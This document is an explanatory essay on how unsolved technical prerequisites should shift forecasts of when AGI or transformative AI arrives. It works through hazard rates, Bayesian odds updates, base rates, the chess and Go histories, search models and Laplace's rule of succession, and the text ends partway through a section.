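# How unsolved technical prerequisites should change forecasts of when a transformative technology arrives

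## Arrival forecasts and how evidence changes them

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a new machine or method will first exist. People have tried it for aircraft, for fusion power and, since the 1950s, for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument is about how far an unsolved problem should move the predicted date, which forecasters who work in probabilities can answer fairly exactly. A sceptic names a problem that nobody has solved, or a task at which the best current system fails, and concludes that the technology is decades off. An enthusiast replies that such problems usually get solved eventually, and leaves the date unchanged.

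An arrival forecast is a probability distribution over the dates when a technology might first exist. It can be drawn as a rising curve that shows, for each year, the chance that the technology has arrived by then. Public discussion mostly uses two numbers from the curve, the chance of arrival by a particular year and the median, which is the year when the curve crosses 50%. Forecasters usually build the whole curve from a few points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes this process for a large recurring survey of AI researchers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

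A median doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported the 2023 round of that survey. The combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would outdo people at every task if science continued undisrupted. The late tail can be longer than the early one. In a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser cited a poll at a 2011 conference on human-level AI in which the median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Those medians came from 30 people and left out five others who had expressed some confidence that human-level AI would never come. A forecast can allow for that possibility with a probability curve that levels off below 100%.

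### Transformative AI and AGI

The choice of which event to forecast can shift an AI forecast's date by more than most arguments about missing prerequisites do. The next round of the same survey took place in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' median forecast was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so some of that 56-year gap must come from the wording of the questions. The survey's organizers said they did not know why the gap was so large.

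Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the definition in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He listed three kinds of system that would probably meet it. The first could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology of that importance. The second could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. The third would be something like surveillance or autonomous weapons, powerful enough to drive such a transition directly. Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this means. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes around the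 Black Death and the two world wars.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Most definitions also limit its cost, but the limit varies. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, requires that the AI cost no more than the human would. As Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute instead requires AGI to beat the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee objects that a rival forecast, "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to judge whether it was right.

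The panel's own median for AGI is 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that respondents first gave the probability of such agreement, then the year, supposing that it happened. The median therefore leaves out the probability they gave to it not happening this century. Some forecasters avoid this problem by forecasting a narrower event. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median for that event moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

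Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a looser term than AGI. A system that sped up science enormously would qualify as transformative even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. An unsolved problem can therefore block AGI without blocking transformative AI, and a forecaster who moves both dates by the same amount overlooks this difference.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate of an unsolved problem is the chance that somebody solves it in the next year, given that it is still unsolved. The same idea applies to the arrival of a whole technology. If the rate is a steady 5% a year, the problem has a 95% chance of staying unsolved for one year, about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) for two years, and about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) for ten. The chance of a solution within ten years is therefore about 40%. This is less than ten times 5% because each later year's 5% applies only if the problem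 is still unsolved by then. At the same rate, the median solution date falls in the fourteenth year, and there is an 8% chance that the problem is still unsolved after fifty years.

The rate need not be steady. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the general formula: the chance of arrival by some year is one minus the product of the chances of "not yet" in every year up to it,

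P(arrival within n years) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ),

where h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. A rate that starts at 2% and gains a percentage point each year gives 49% within ten years, more than the steady 5%, although it spends its first three years below it.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the yearly chances behind a published curve. The 2023 survey's 10% by 2027 implies a chance of about 2.6% a year. Rising from there to 50% by 2047 requires about 2.9% a year, so the researchers' combined answer was close to a flat rate of a little under 3%. The 2042 median from the following round corresponds to a flat rate of about 3.8%, so moving the median five years earlier raises the yearly chance by only about one percentage point.

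If a forecaster knew that a technology had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, ten years without it would not change the forecast, and the chance of arrival in the next ten would still be about 40%. A wait is informative only to someone who is unsure of the rate, because it makes low rates more probable relative to high ones. Nobody knows the rate for an unprecedented technology, so waits are informative, and how much a wait should change the forecast depends on what the forecaster believed before it began.

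### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update, and it is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 40% is 40 to 60, or 2:3. The rule says:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

A forecaster starts with the 40% probability above, where "soon" means that the technology arrives within ten years and "late" means that it does not. A year then passes without progress on a problem that must be solved first. The forecaster judges that such a year has a 60% chance of occurring if the technology is coming soon and a 90% chance if it is coming late. The likelihood ratio for "soon" is therefore 60/90, or two thirds, which changes the odds from 2:3 to 4:9 and lowers the probability from 40% to 31%.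 If the forecaster instead decides that years without progress are common even shortly before success, and puts the chances at 85% and 90%, the same year lowers the probability only to just under 39%.

So an observation should push a forecast later only to the extent that it is more probable if the technology arrives late than if it arrives soon. How discouraging the observation feels, or how hard the problem looks, does not matter. An observation that was bound to occur either way should not change the forecast. People who disagree about the forecast can focus on whether the 60% and the 90% are right.

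Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI recounts that David Levy asked participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. It happened in 1997. One participant named that year, thirteen guessed too early, twenty-eight guessed between 1998 and 2056 (eleven of them 2010 or later), and one said never. The fact that no program could yet beat the champion did not help forecasters choose between early and late dates, because it would have been true in 1989 whether the event was eight years away or sixty. The rate of improvement did help. Chess programs had been improving at a regular pace for two decades, and people who extrapolated that trend landed almost exactly on 1997, though one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence for extrapolating trends in general.

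The rule can also show what a change in forecast assumes. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, amid a run of AI-assisted scientific results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem dating from 1859. His odds went from 1:1 to 65:35, or about 1.9:1. If those results account for the whole change, he must have judged them nearly twice as probable if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it does not. Somebody who thinks AI would be proving famous theorems by now even if AGI were ten years away should judge the two probabilities to be closer, and so raise their forecast less.

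### The outside view and the inside view

A forecaster can base starting odds on how similar projects turned out. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

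The first set of answers came from the inside view, which is based on the plan, the progress so far and the remaining work. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which starts from a base rate, meaning how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. Kahneman attributes the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome to luck. He advises taking the base rate as an anchor and then adjusting it for what is known about the particular case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), he and Dan Lovallo traced overoptimistic forecasts in organisations to the inside view. Writers on AI have since stretched both terms far beyond these meanings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* lists trend lines, expert surveys and plain intuition among the things now called the outside view. The term is useful in its original sense of statistics from comparable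 cases.

A list of unsolved problems belongs to the inside view. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast for Open Philanthropy, at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, rested heavily on such a list. His technical advisers drew up the "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people manage and that researchers had not yet reproduced. He thought the list was fairly short, and wrote that a longer and more varied one could have led him to a much lower figure. He also noted that it could mislead in either direction, since the advisers might have missed problems, while several problems on the list might share a solution. Kahneman's team made only the first mistake, planning for the chapters it could foresee and leaving out the illnesses, divorces and quarrels with officials that took up years.

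A list of unsolved prerequisites does not by itself give an arrival date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds AGI to a demanding standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as problems that researchers must solve first. In October he put AGI two to three years away, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Some less prominent researchers also hold both beliefs. In a small poll of 103 of them that month, summarised in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought that it already existed or would come within five years, so at least 18% held both views. Forecasting a date also requires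 an estimate of how quickly problems of this kind get solved, which is a question about base rates.

A forecaster combining the two views can count the same difficulty twice by taking a base rate from past technologies and then lowering it because this technology has an unsolved problem. Those technologies took a long time to arrive largely because they had unsolved problems too. Davidson's outside-view estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036, for instance, already allows for the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Halving it to about 4% because AI cannot yet learn continually is right only if continual learning is a worse obstacle than comparable technologies faced at a similar distance from success. Fox's "below average, but not by much" is the right kind of judgment because it compares the technology with others in its class. Optimists can make the opposite mistake. A trend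 that continued through past obstacles already reflects their solution, so raising the forecast because the field tends to solve its problems counts those successes again.

The forecaster then has two likelihood ratios left to estimate. The first is how much more probable it is that a prerequisite would still be unsolved today if the technology is far off than if it is near. A prerequisite is a problem that somebody must solve before the technology can exist by any route. The second is how much more probable a specific failure observed in a candidate technology is if arrival is late than if it is soon. A candidate technology is an existing system that might develop into the transformative one.

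## When an unsolved problem is a true prerequisite

People use the word "prerequisite" for four different things, and only two of them block every route to a technology.

Some prerequisites follow from the definition of the goal. A machine that does all paid work has to be able to drive, because driving is paid work. Others come from physics or mathematics. A heavier-than-air craft has to produce as much lift as it weighs, whatever its design. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves in Go at about 250 a turn and the length of a game at about 150 turns, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could search them all, so every strong Go program needs a way to ignore nearly all of these sequences.

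Some prerequisites apply to only one way of building a technology. A petrol car needs a way to ignite its fuel, but an electric car does not. People assume other prerequisites are necessary because nobody can think of a way to do without them. In 1901, for example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb supposed that a useful aircraft would require a new metal or a new force of nature.

People often assume something is a prerequisite because the one example that already works has it. The only strong chess players used to be people, who play chess with the same minds they use for everything else. Their success showed one way to play strong chess but gave little evidence about whether there were others. One way to check a supposed prerequisite is to describe a system that reaches the goal without it. The prerequisite is supported if the description is contradictory, like a machine that does all paid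 work but cannot drive, or impossible in practice, like a Go program that searches every line of play. It is not supported if the description only sounds odd, like a chess champion that knows nothing except chess.

### How the goal sets the list

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* defines human-level AI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under that definition, robots that can plumb a house or turn a patient in bed are a prerequisite, and a forecaster who thinks such robots are thirty years off must put human-level AI at least that far away. Davidson's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so it does not require robots.

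AI that speeds up scientific research may not need robots, because it could do the mathematics, write the software and choose the experiments while human technicians did the bench work. But in fields where experiments take up most of the time, faster thinking helps only a little. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world mainly through those fields should count robots as a prerequisite.

Davidson points out that many definitions of AGI are conjunctions of several requirements, and he describes four kinds. The first lists jobs that AI must automate, such as driving, teaching and consulting. The second lists subfields of AI research, such as human-level vision, language processing, planning and social skills. The third lists abilities that a system would supposedly need, including good exploration, good memory, learning from few examples and hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller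 goals). The fourth requires human ability in virtually every cognitive domain.

The lists of jobs and of cognitive domains describe what AGI has to do. If teaching is on the list, a system that cannot teach is not AGI, however it is designed. The list of abilities mostly describes how a system might do those things. A program that matched people at every cognitive task would be AGI by Davidson's definition even if researchers found nothing inside it that resembled hierarchical planning, so hierarchical planning is not a strict prerequisite. The list of subfields mixes the two. "Planning" could mean producing good plans, which anyone can check from the system's output, or using a particular method.

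Lists of deep learning's limitations tend to mix the two meanings as well. AI Impacts collects several abilities that researchers have called both necessary and out of reach of current methods, including common sense and the learning of symbolic rules. The group notes that either part of such a claim can be disputed. Common sense is more clearly necessary, since a system that regularly misjudged everyday situations would fail at many jobs however it worked internally. The case for learning symbolic rules is weaker because an employer has no reason to care whether a system follows rules or statistical patterns.

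### Chess

Hofstadter's prediction about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is a famous case of a supposed prerequisite that turned out to be only an assumption. In a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs might come to beat everyone, he thought, but they would be generally intelligent, as moody as people and liable to prefer a conversation about poetry. He believed that play at that level required the ability to step outside the game and look at it from above, and that a program with this ability would not stay confined to chess.

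Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, had no such ability. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe the standard recipe for a strong chess program. The program builds a branching tree of its legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches by adding up the value of the pieces and of the squares they stand on. It cuts off branches that contain obviously bad play so that it can search the others more deeply, and it runs on the fastest hardware available. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but Davis remarks that it could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?"

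In February 1996, Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but had not yet beaten him in a match. Hofstadter already conceded, in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, that a chess player can "bypass deep thinking", much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

According to the same article, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast a computer champion too early. In 1957 he predicted one within ten years, and he helped design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking. He later admitted he had not expected machines to match people through brute force rather than selective search. Both men thought a champion would have to play somewhat as people do, but they disagreed about how hard human thinking would be to program. Hofstadter concluded that a champion would have to wait for general intelligence, while Simon concluded that one was close. A false prerequisite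 can therefore make a forecast too early as well as too late.

### Go

After Deep Blue won at chess, Go became the game that supposedly needed real intelligence. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) quoted David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs. He called brute-force search worthless for Go and said a program would have to "play smart like a person". The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go.

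They had good reasons. By the newspaper's figures, a Go player chooses among about 200 moves a turn, against 35 in chess, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half per move to look seven moves ahead for each side. The search would not have helped much anyway, because nobody knew how to score the positions at the end of it. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it, and experts judged positions by a sense of pattern they could not turn into rules. Fotland had given his program about 1,100 patterns by hand, but The New York Times reported that a newcomer could learn within months to beat any existing program.

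Programmers first avoided the scoring problem by using Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't score positions at all. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many times, and favours moves that often lead to wins. In its simplest form it needs only the rules. In 2009, a program developed by Schaeffer and colleagues used this method to beat a world-class player on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, such programs had reached only strong amateur level by 2014, and progress had slowed. The three researchers called the traditional method of searching and then scoring extremely difficult in Go, "perhaps impossible", and thought it best to skip the scoring.

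Fifteen months later, in October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that scored positions, beat the European champion five games to nil. Silver and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 million positions from human games to predict experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They trained another network on 30 million positions from the program's own games to estimate who would win. AlphaGo's search used the first network to select which moves to examine, and scored positions using the second network and fast Monte Carlo simulated games. Even without the simulated games, AlphaGo beat every other Go program. Against the European champion, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

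The Go pessimists were therefore partly right. AlphaGo did recognise patterns, and in 1997 nobody could build a machine that did so well enough to win. They were wrong to think that programmers would have to write the patterns as rules, and AlphaGo's victory was not the sign of general intelligence that many had expected. Some optimists were also wrong about the method. *Forget chess*, a 2002 ChessBase commentary, predicted that number-crunching would succeed before any imitation of human intuition, as it had in chess.

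Being right about the method did not ensure an accurate date either. *Wired* magazine's *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reports that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, guessed in 2007 that a computer champion was about ten years away, and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part. He was roughly right about the date but wrong about the method, since AlphaGo used Monte Carlo methods when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Rémi Coulom had backed an important part of the winning method by writing a leading Monte Carlo program, yet he guessed in 2014 that a win without a handicap would take "maybe ten years". It took less than two.

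Accounts of the win somewhat overstate how surprising it was. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away, and Google's public announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), makes the same claim. Their paper cites three works for it. Two date from 2000 and 2002, when "at least a decade" was correct. The third is the *Wired* article with Coulom's guess, and Coulom added that he did not like making predictions.

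### Whether shortcuts exist for broader goals

The shortcuts that worked in chess and Go do not show that shortcuts are common. People remember Hofstadter's prediction because it failed, and few write about supposed prerequisites that turned out to be necessary. Both games also suit shortcuts unusually well. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the result is clear, so a program can succeed without any information about the rest of the world.

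John McCarthy argued in *AI as Sport* (1997) that harder problems would still require the features of human play that chess programs had replaced with computing power. Davis defends Hofstadter on similar grounds. Kasparov won the 1996 match by working out where Deep Blue was weak, which meant thinking about the game from outside it, and Davis holds that a reasoner who can do this is immeasurably more adaptable than one who cannot. Chess did not require that adaptability, but AGI does by definition. The best argument for taking a list of missing abilities seriously is that a broad goal requires many abilities that a program can do without when its goal is narrow.

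On the other side, anyone who calls a problem necessary is making a claim about every possible design, including designs that nobody has thought of, whereas a builder needs only one that works. Hofstadter, Fotland and Schaeffer's team knew their subjects well, but they were judging by the methods of their day. This argument is strongest against claims about a system's inner workings, such as the need for symbolic rules. It is weak against claims that a system needs an ability the work itself demands, and the argument from broad goals is strongest for those. The two sides should therefore settle which kind of claimed prerequisite they are discussing before they argue about dates.

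### Putting a number on necessity

A forecaster who is unsure whether a problem is necessary can say so with a probability. Suppose that a problem is 70% likely to be necessary and 30% likely to be solved by 2035, and that everything else the technology needs is 50% likely to be ready by then. Someone who takes the problem's necessity as certain multiplies 30% by 50% and gets 15%. But the problem stops the technology only if it is both necessary and unsolved, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. It is out of the way in the remaining 51% of cases, and half of 51% is about 26%. In general,

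P(arrival) = e × (1 − n(1 − s)),

where n is the chance that the problem is necessary, s the chance that somebody solves it in time, and e the chance that everything else is ready. The table keeps e at 50%.

| Chance that the problem is necessary | Arrival if the chance of a solution is 5% | Arrival if it is 30% | Arrival if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 90% | 7% | 19% | 32% |
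| 70% | 17% | 26% | 36% |
| 50% | 26% | 33% | 40% |

Whether a problem is a true prerequisite matters most when a solution looks unlikely. If a solution is 60% likely, lowering the probability that it is necessary from 100% to 70% raises the forecast only from 30% to 36%. If a solution is 5% likely, the same change multiplies the forecast by more than six. A sceptic who cites the hardest problem in the field therefore needs the strongest evidence that the technology can't arrive without a solution.

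The 26% forecast is too high in one respect, because it assumes that if the problem is unnecessary, another route will be ready by 2035. By about 2005, Go programmers had a route that avoided scoring positions, but ten years later it had still not produced a champion. Suppose that the other route, if there is one, has an even chance of being ready in time. The cases in which the problem is unsolved but unnecessary make up 21% of the total (0.7 × 0.3), and only half of them now count, so the forecast falls to about 20%. Davidson's model of AGI as a conjunction assumes that every part is required and leaves out alternative routes, which he names as a subject for future work.

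### Problems missing from the list

A list of prerequisites can also be too short, and then solving everything on it will not bring the technology. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of expert systems, 1980s programs that applied rules written by human specialists. The specialists left out everyday knowledge that they used without noticing, so the programs failed in situations that the rules did not cover.

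Mitchell thinks such omissions are hard to avoid because people are largely unconscious of how complex their own thinking is. Walking down a crowded pavement feels easy and long division feels hard, so a list of prerequisites based on introspection will probably include long division and omit walking. She cites forecasts of self-driving cars as a recent example. In 2016 *Business Insider* expected ten million of them on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. Neither forecast came true on time. Most adults drive without much thought, which may be why so many people underestimated how much a car would have to understand.

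She also revives what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the belief that any improvement in AI programs is progress along a single path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Chess shows how people can make this error when a program takes a shortcut. If Hofstadter had been right, a computer chess champion would have had general intelligence. Deep Blue won without it, so the victory removed an item from many people's lists but brought AGI much less close than they would once have supposed.

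A forecaster can also put a number on the allowance for missing items. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that researchers will solve every named problem by 2035, a 50% chance that the list is complete, and, if it is incomplete, a 40% chance that researchers will also find and solve whatever is missing by then. The chance of arrival is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 56%. Even if researchers solved the whole list tomorrow, the forecast for 2035 would rise only to 70%. In the earlier example, the unnamed problems belong in the 50% for "everything else". Someone who sees only one unsolved problem will be tempted to set that figure at 100%, which would double the forecast from 26% to 51%.

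Past disappointments justify some allowance for unnamed problems. It should be larger when nobody has yet tried a system on most of the work that the goal covers, and smaller when people already use one for that work every day. Prerequisites are easiest to overlook while a system exists only on paper or in demonstrations. Once many people use it for the real job, the missing abilities show up as failures and somebody adds them to the list of prerequisites, as happened with expert systems. An estimate from base rates already includes such an allowance.

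## What years of failure say about a single problem

When researchers have worked on a real prerequisite for decades without success, their failure can suggest that the remaining wait will be even longer or that a solution is due, or it can suggest neither, depending on how the search works. Sceptics tend to draw the first conclusion, and some optimists draw the second.

### A known, steady chance

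When a forecaster knows the hazard rate and it is constant, past failures don't change the expected remaining wait. A player who has rolled a fair 20-sided die 50 times without getting a 1 will still need 20 more rolls on average, the same as at the start.

Forecasters who reason this way about research assume that they know the number of sides. Sometimes they do this without noticing, by treating their estimate of the yearly chance as a fixed property of the problem. Psychologists have found the same habit in the simpler case of a person searching a desk.

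### Searching a finite set

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds each one empty. After each failure, the searcher can work out the chance that the letter is in the desk at all and the chance that it is in the next drawer.

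Call the starting chance L₀ (here 0.8), the number of drawers n (here 8) and the number of empty drawers so far i. Before the search begins, the chance that the letter is in one of the drawers still to come is L₀ × (n − i)/n. The chance that the first i drawers will turn out empty is 1 − L₀ × i/n, since the only way to avoid that result is for the letter to be in one of them. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the chance that the letter is in the desk, given i failures:

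Lᵢ = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀).

The remaining n − i drawers share that chance equally, so the chance for the next drawer is

Sᵢ = L₀ / (n − iL₀).

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

As more drawers turn out to be empty, the long-run hope of finding the item somewhere in the desk falls, while the short-run hope of finding it in the next drawer rises. An easier way to get the same numbers is to imagine ten equally likely places, the eight drawers and two outside the desk. Each empty drawer removes one place. After four failures, six places remain, four of them in the desk, so the chance that the item is in the desk is 4/6 and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/6.

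Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and an equivalent one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running, to 61 students in Massachusetts. Some questions asked for numbers and others only for which way each chance moved. No student produced a correct set of numbers, and only 12 got both directions right. In about two thirds of the answers, students held one of the two chances fixed. Some kept the letter's chance of being in the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, and one of them compared the search to a lottery. Others kept each drawer at 10%, as if it were a side of a die. Falk and colleagues suspect that statistics teaching is partly to blame, because students learn that earlier coin tosses don't affect the next one and then apply the lesson to a desk, where earlier results do matter.

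One student, outside the group of 61, solved the problem by thinking of the ten places. The researchers then tried a new version in which the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of 54 new students gave the right numbers, but none of the 54 could then solve the bus problem. A forecaster has reason to work this out on paper, since intuition about it is poor even among people who have just seen how it works.

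A research problem resembles the desk when it has a limited number of candidate answers and each experiment eliminates some of them. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) uses malaria as an example. Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, and researchers could then test soil, water, birds and mosquitoes as possible carriers. Failing to find the parasite in soil might mean that the available methods could not detect it anywhere, in which case later tests would fail too. But if the methods did work, the failure made the remaining candidates more likely. Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes carry the parasite.

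In Benkert and Letina's model, at most one of many possible projects will succeed, and perhaps none will. Projects differ in cost, and the most expensive cost more than any prize could justify. A rational researcher who starts searching never gives up, because each failure makes every remaining project slightly more likely to succeed. The researcher's effort still shrinks over time as only costly projects are left. Benkert and Letina conclude that a reasonable response to past failures may look like stubbornness to an outsider.

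Their result depends on all the projects being equally likely to succeed, but researchers usually have some idea where to look and try the best prospects first. Suppose the letter has a 40% chance of being in the top drawer, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and 10% in the rest of the desk. If the top drawer is empty, the chance for the second rises to 20/60, or 33%. If that one is empty too, the chance for the third rises to 10/40, or 25%. Both chances are higher than when the search began, yet each drawer is less likely to hold the letter than the one opened before it was. A field that has already tried its best ideas can be in this position even if a solution exists.

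### Places that only look empty

In the drawer example, opening a drawer settles whether the letter is in it, but real searches can miss things. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, search teams listened for the beacons on its flight recorders and twice scanned parts of the ocean floor with sonar, but did not find the wreck. French investigators then asked a team of analysts to work out where it was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts scattered 75,000 possible positions over a circle 40 nautical miles in radius, with more of them in likelier areas. They then multiplied the probability of each position by the chance that the failed searches would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

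Positions that good sonar had covered therefore lost nearly all their probability, while those that a poor search had covered kept much of theirs. In 2011 a new search based on this map found the wreck within a week. According to *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the maps suggest that the search for the beacons had passed over the crash site without detecting anything. If the planners had crossed off that area as searched, the new expedition would not have looked there.

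The same correction changes the desk problem. If the searcher overlooks a letter half the time, the chance that it is in the desk after one search of all eight drawers is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. A perfect search would have reduced that chance to zero. Trying a sound idea with too little computing power or the wrong materials is like overlooking the letter. Scoring Go positions looked like an empty drawer for years because programmers' tools were too weak, until AlphaGo did it with neural networks.

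Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has checked and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, the probability that the letter is in her desk is still 61%, compared with 33% for an orderly searcher, but her chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 10% to under 8%. Both of her probabilities fall with every failure. When research groups don't share their failures, a field's search becomes more like the professor's, because other groups will repeat the same failed approaches.

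### Unknown difficulty

Most open problems have neither a list of drawers nor a known yearly chance of being solved. Each year of work on one is like a roll of a die with an unknown number of sides, where a 1 means success. Suppose a bag holds a 10-sided die, a 100-sided die and a 10,000-sided die, and a player draws one at random and rolls it 56 times without getting a 1. The chance of such a run is 0.3% with the 10-sided die, 57% with the 100-sided one and over 99% with the largest. By Bayes' rule, the three dice, equally likely at first, now have probabilities of about 0.2%, 36% and 63%. The chance of a 1 on the next roll has fallen to 0.4%, from 3.7% before the first roll.

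Almost all of that fall comes from eliminating the 10-sided die. The failures are much weaker evidence about which of the other two dice it is. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this point about AI in 2012, in a passage reprinted in the online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter. They reasoned that 56 years without AI were strong evidence against a 10% yearly chance, but barely helped distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

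Laplace's rule of succession extends the bag example to every possible chance of success. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n trials with s successes, the chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the trials began. With no successes, it is 1/(n + 2).

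Davidson first applied the plain rule to AGI, counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which most people regard as the start of AI research. By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

He did not trust this figure, because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Nobody should have believed that, since ambitious projects hardly ever succeed immediately. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives a similar example from 1950, soon after a second country acquired nuclear weapons, when the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war that year at 50%. If the initial estimate is too high, the forecast stays too high for a long time. The plain rule does less harm when a long run of the same result is the best evidence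 available, as when forecasting how long Christianity will last.

The rule also gives different answers depending on how one divides up the time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet as well. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Their remedy is a formula that does not depend on the unit. After T years without success, the chance of no success in the next t years is

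1 / (1 + t/T).

For the seismologists this gives 50%. In general, the median remaining wait equals the wait so far, so a problem that has been open for 30 years has an even chance of staying open for another 30. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is a poor guide when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait and little time has passed. Many of the hardest research problems meet both conditions.

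### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the starting point. The first-trial probability is the chance of success that one would have given the first year of effort, before seeing any failures. A second number, which he calls virtual successes, determines how fast the estimate moves. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and the number of virtual successes is v, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

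1 / (N + n/v).

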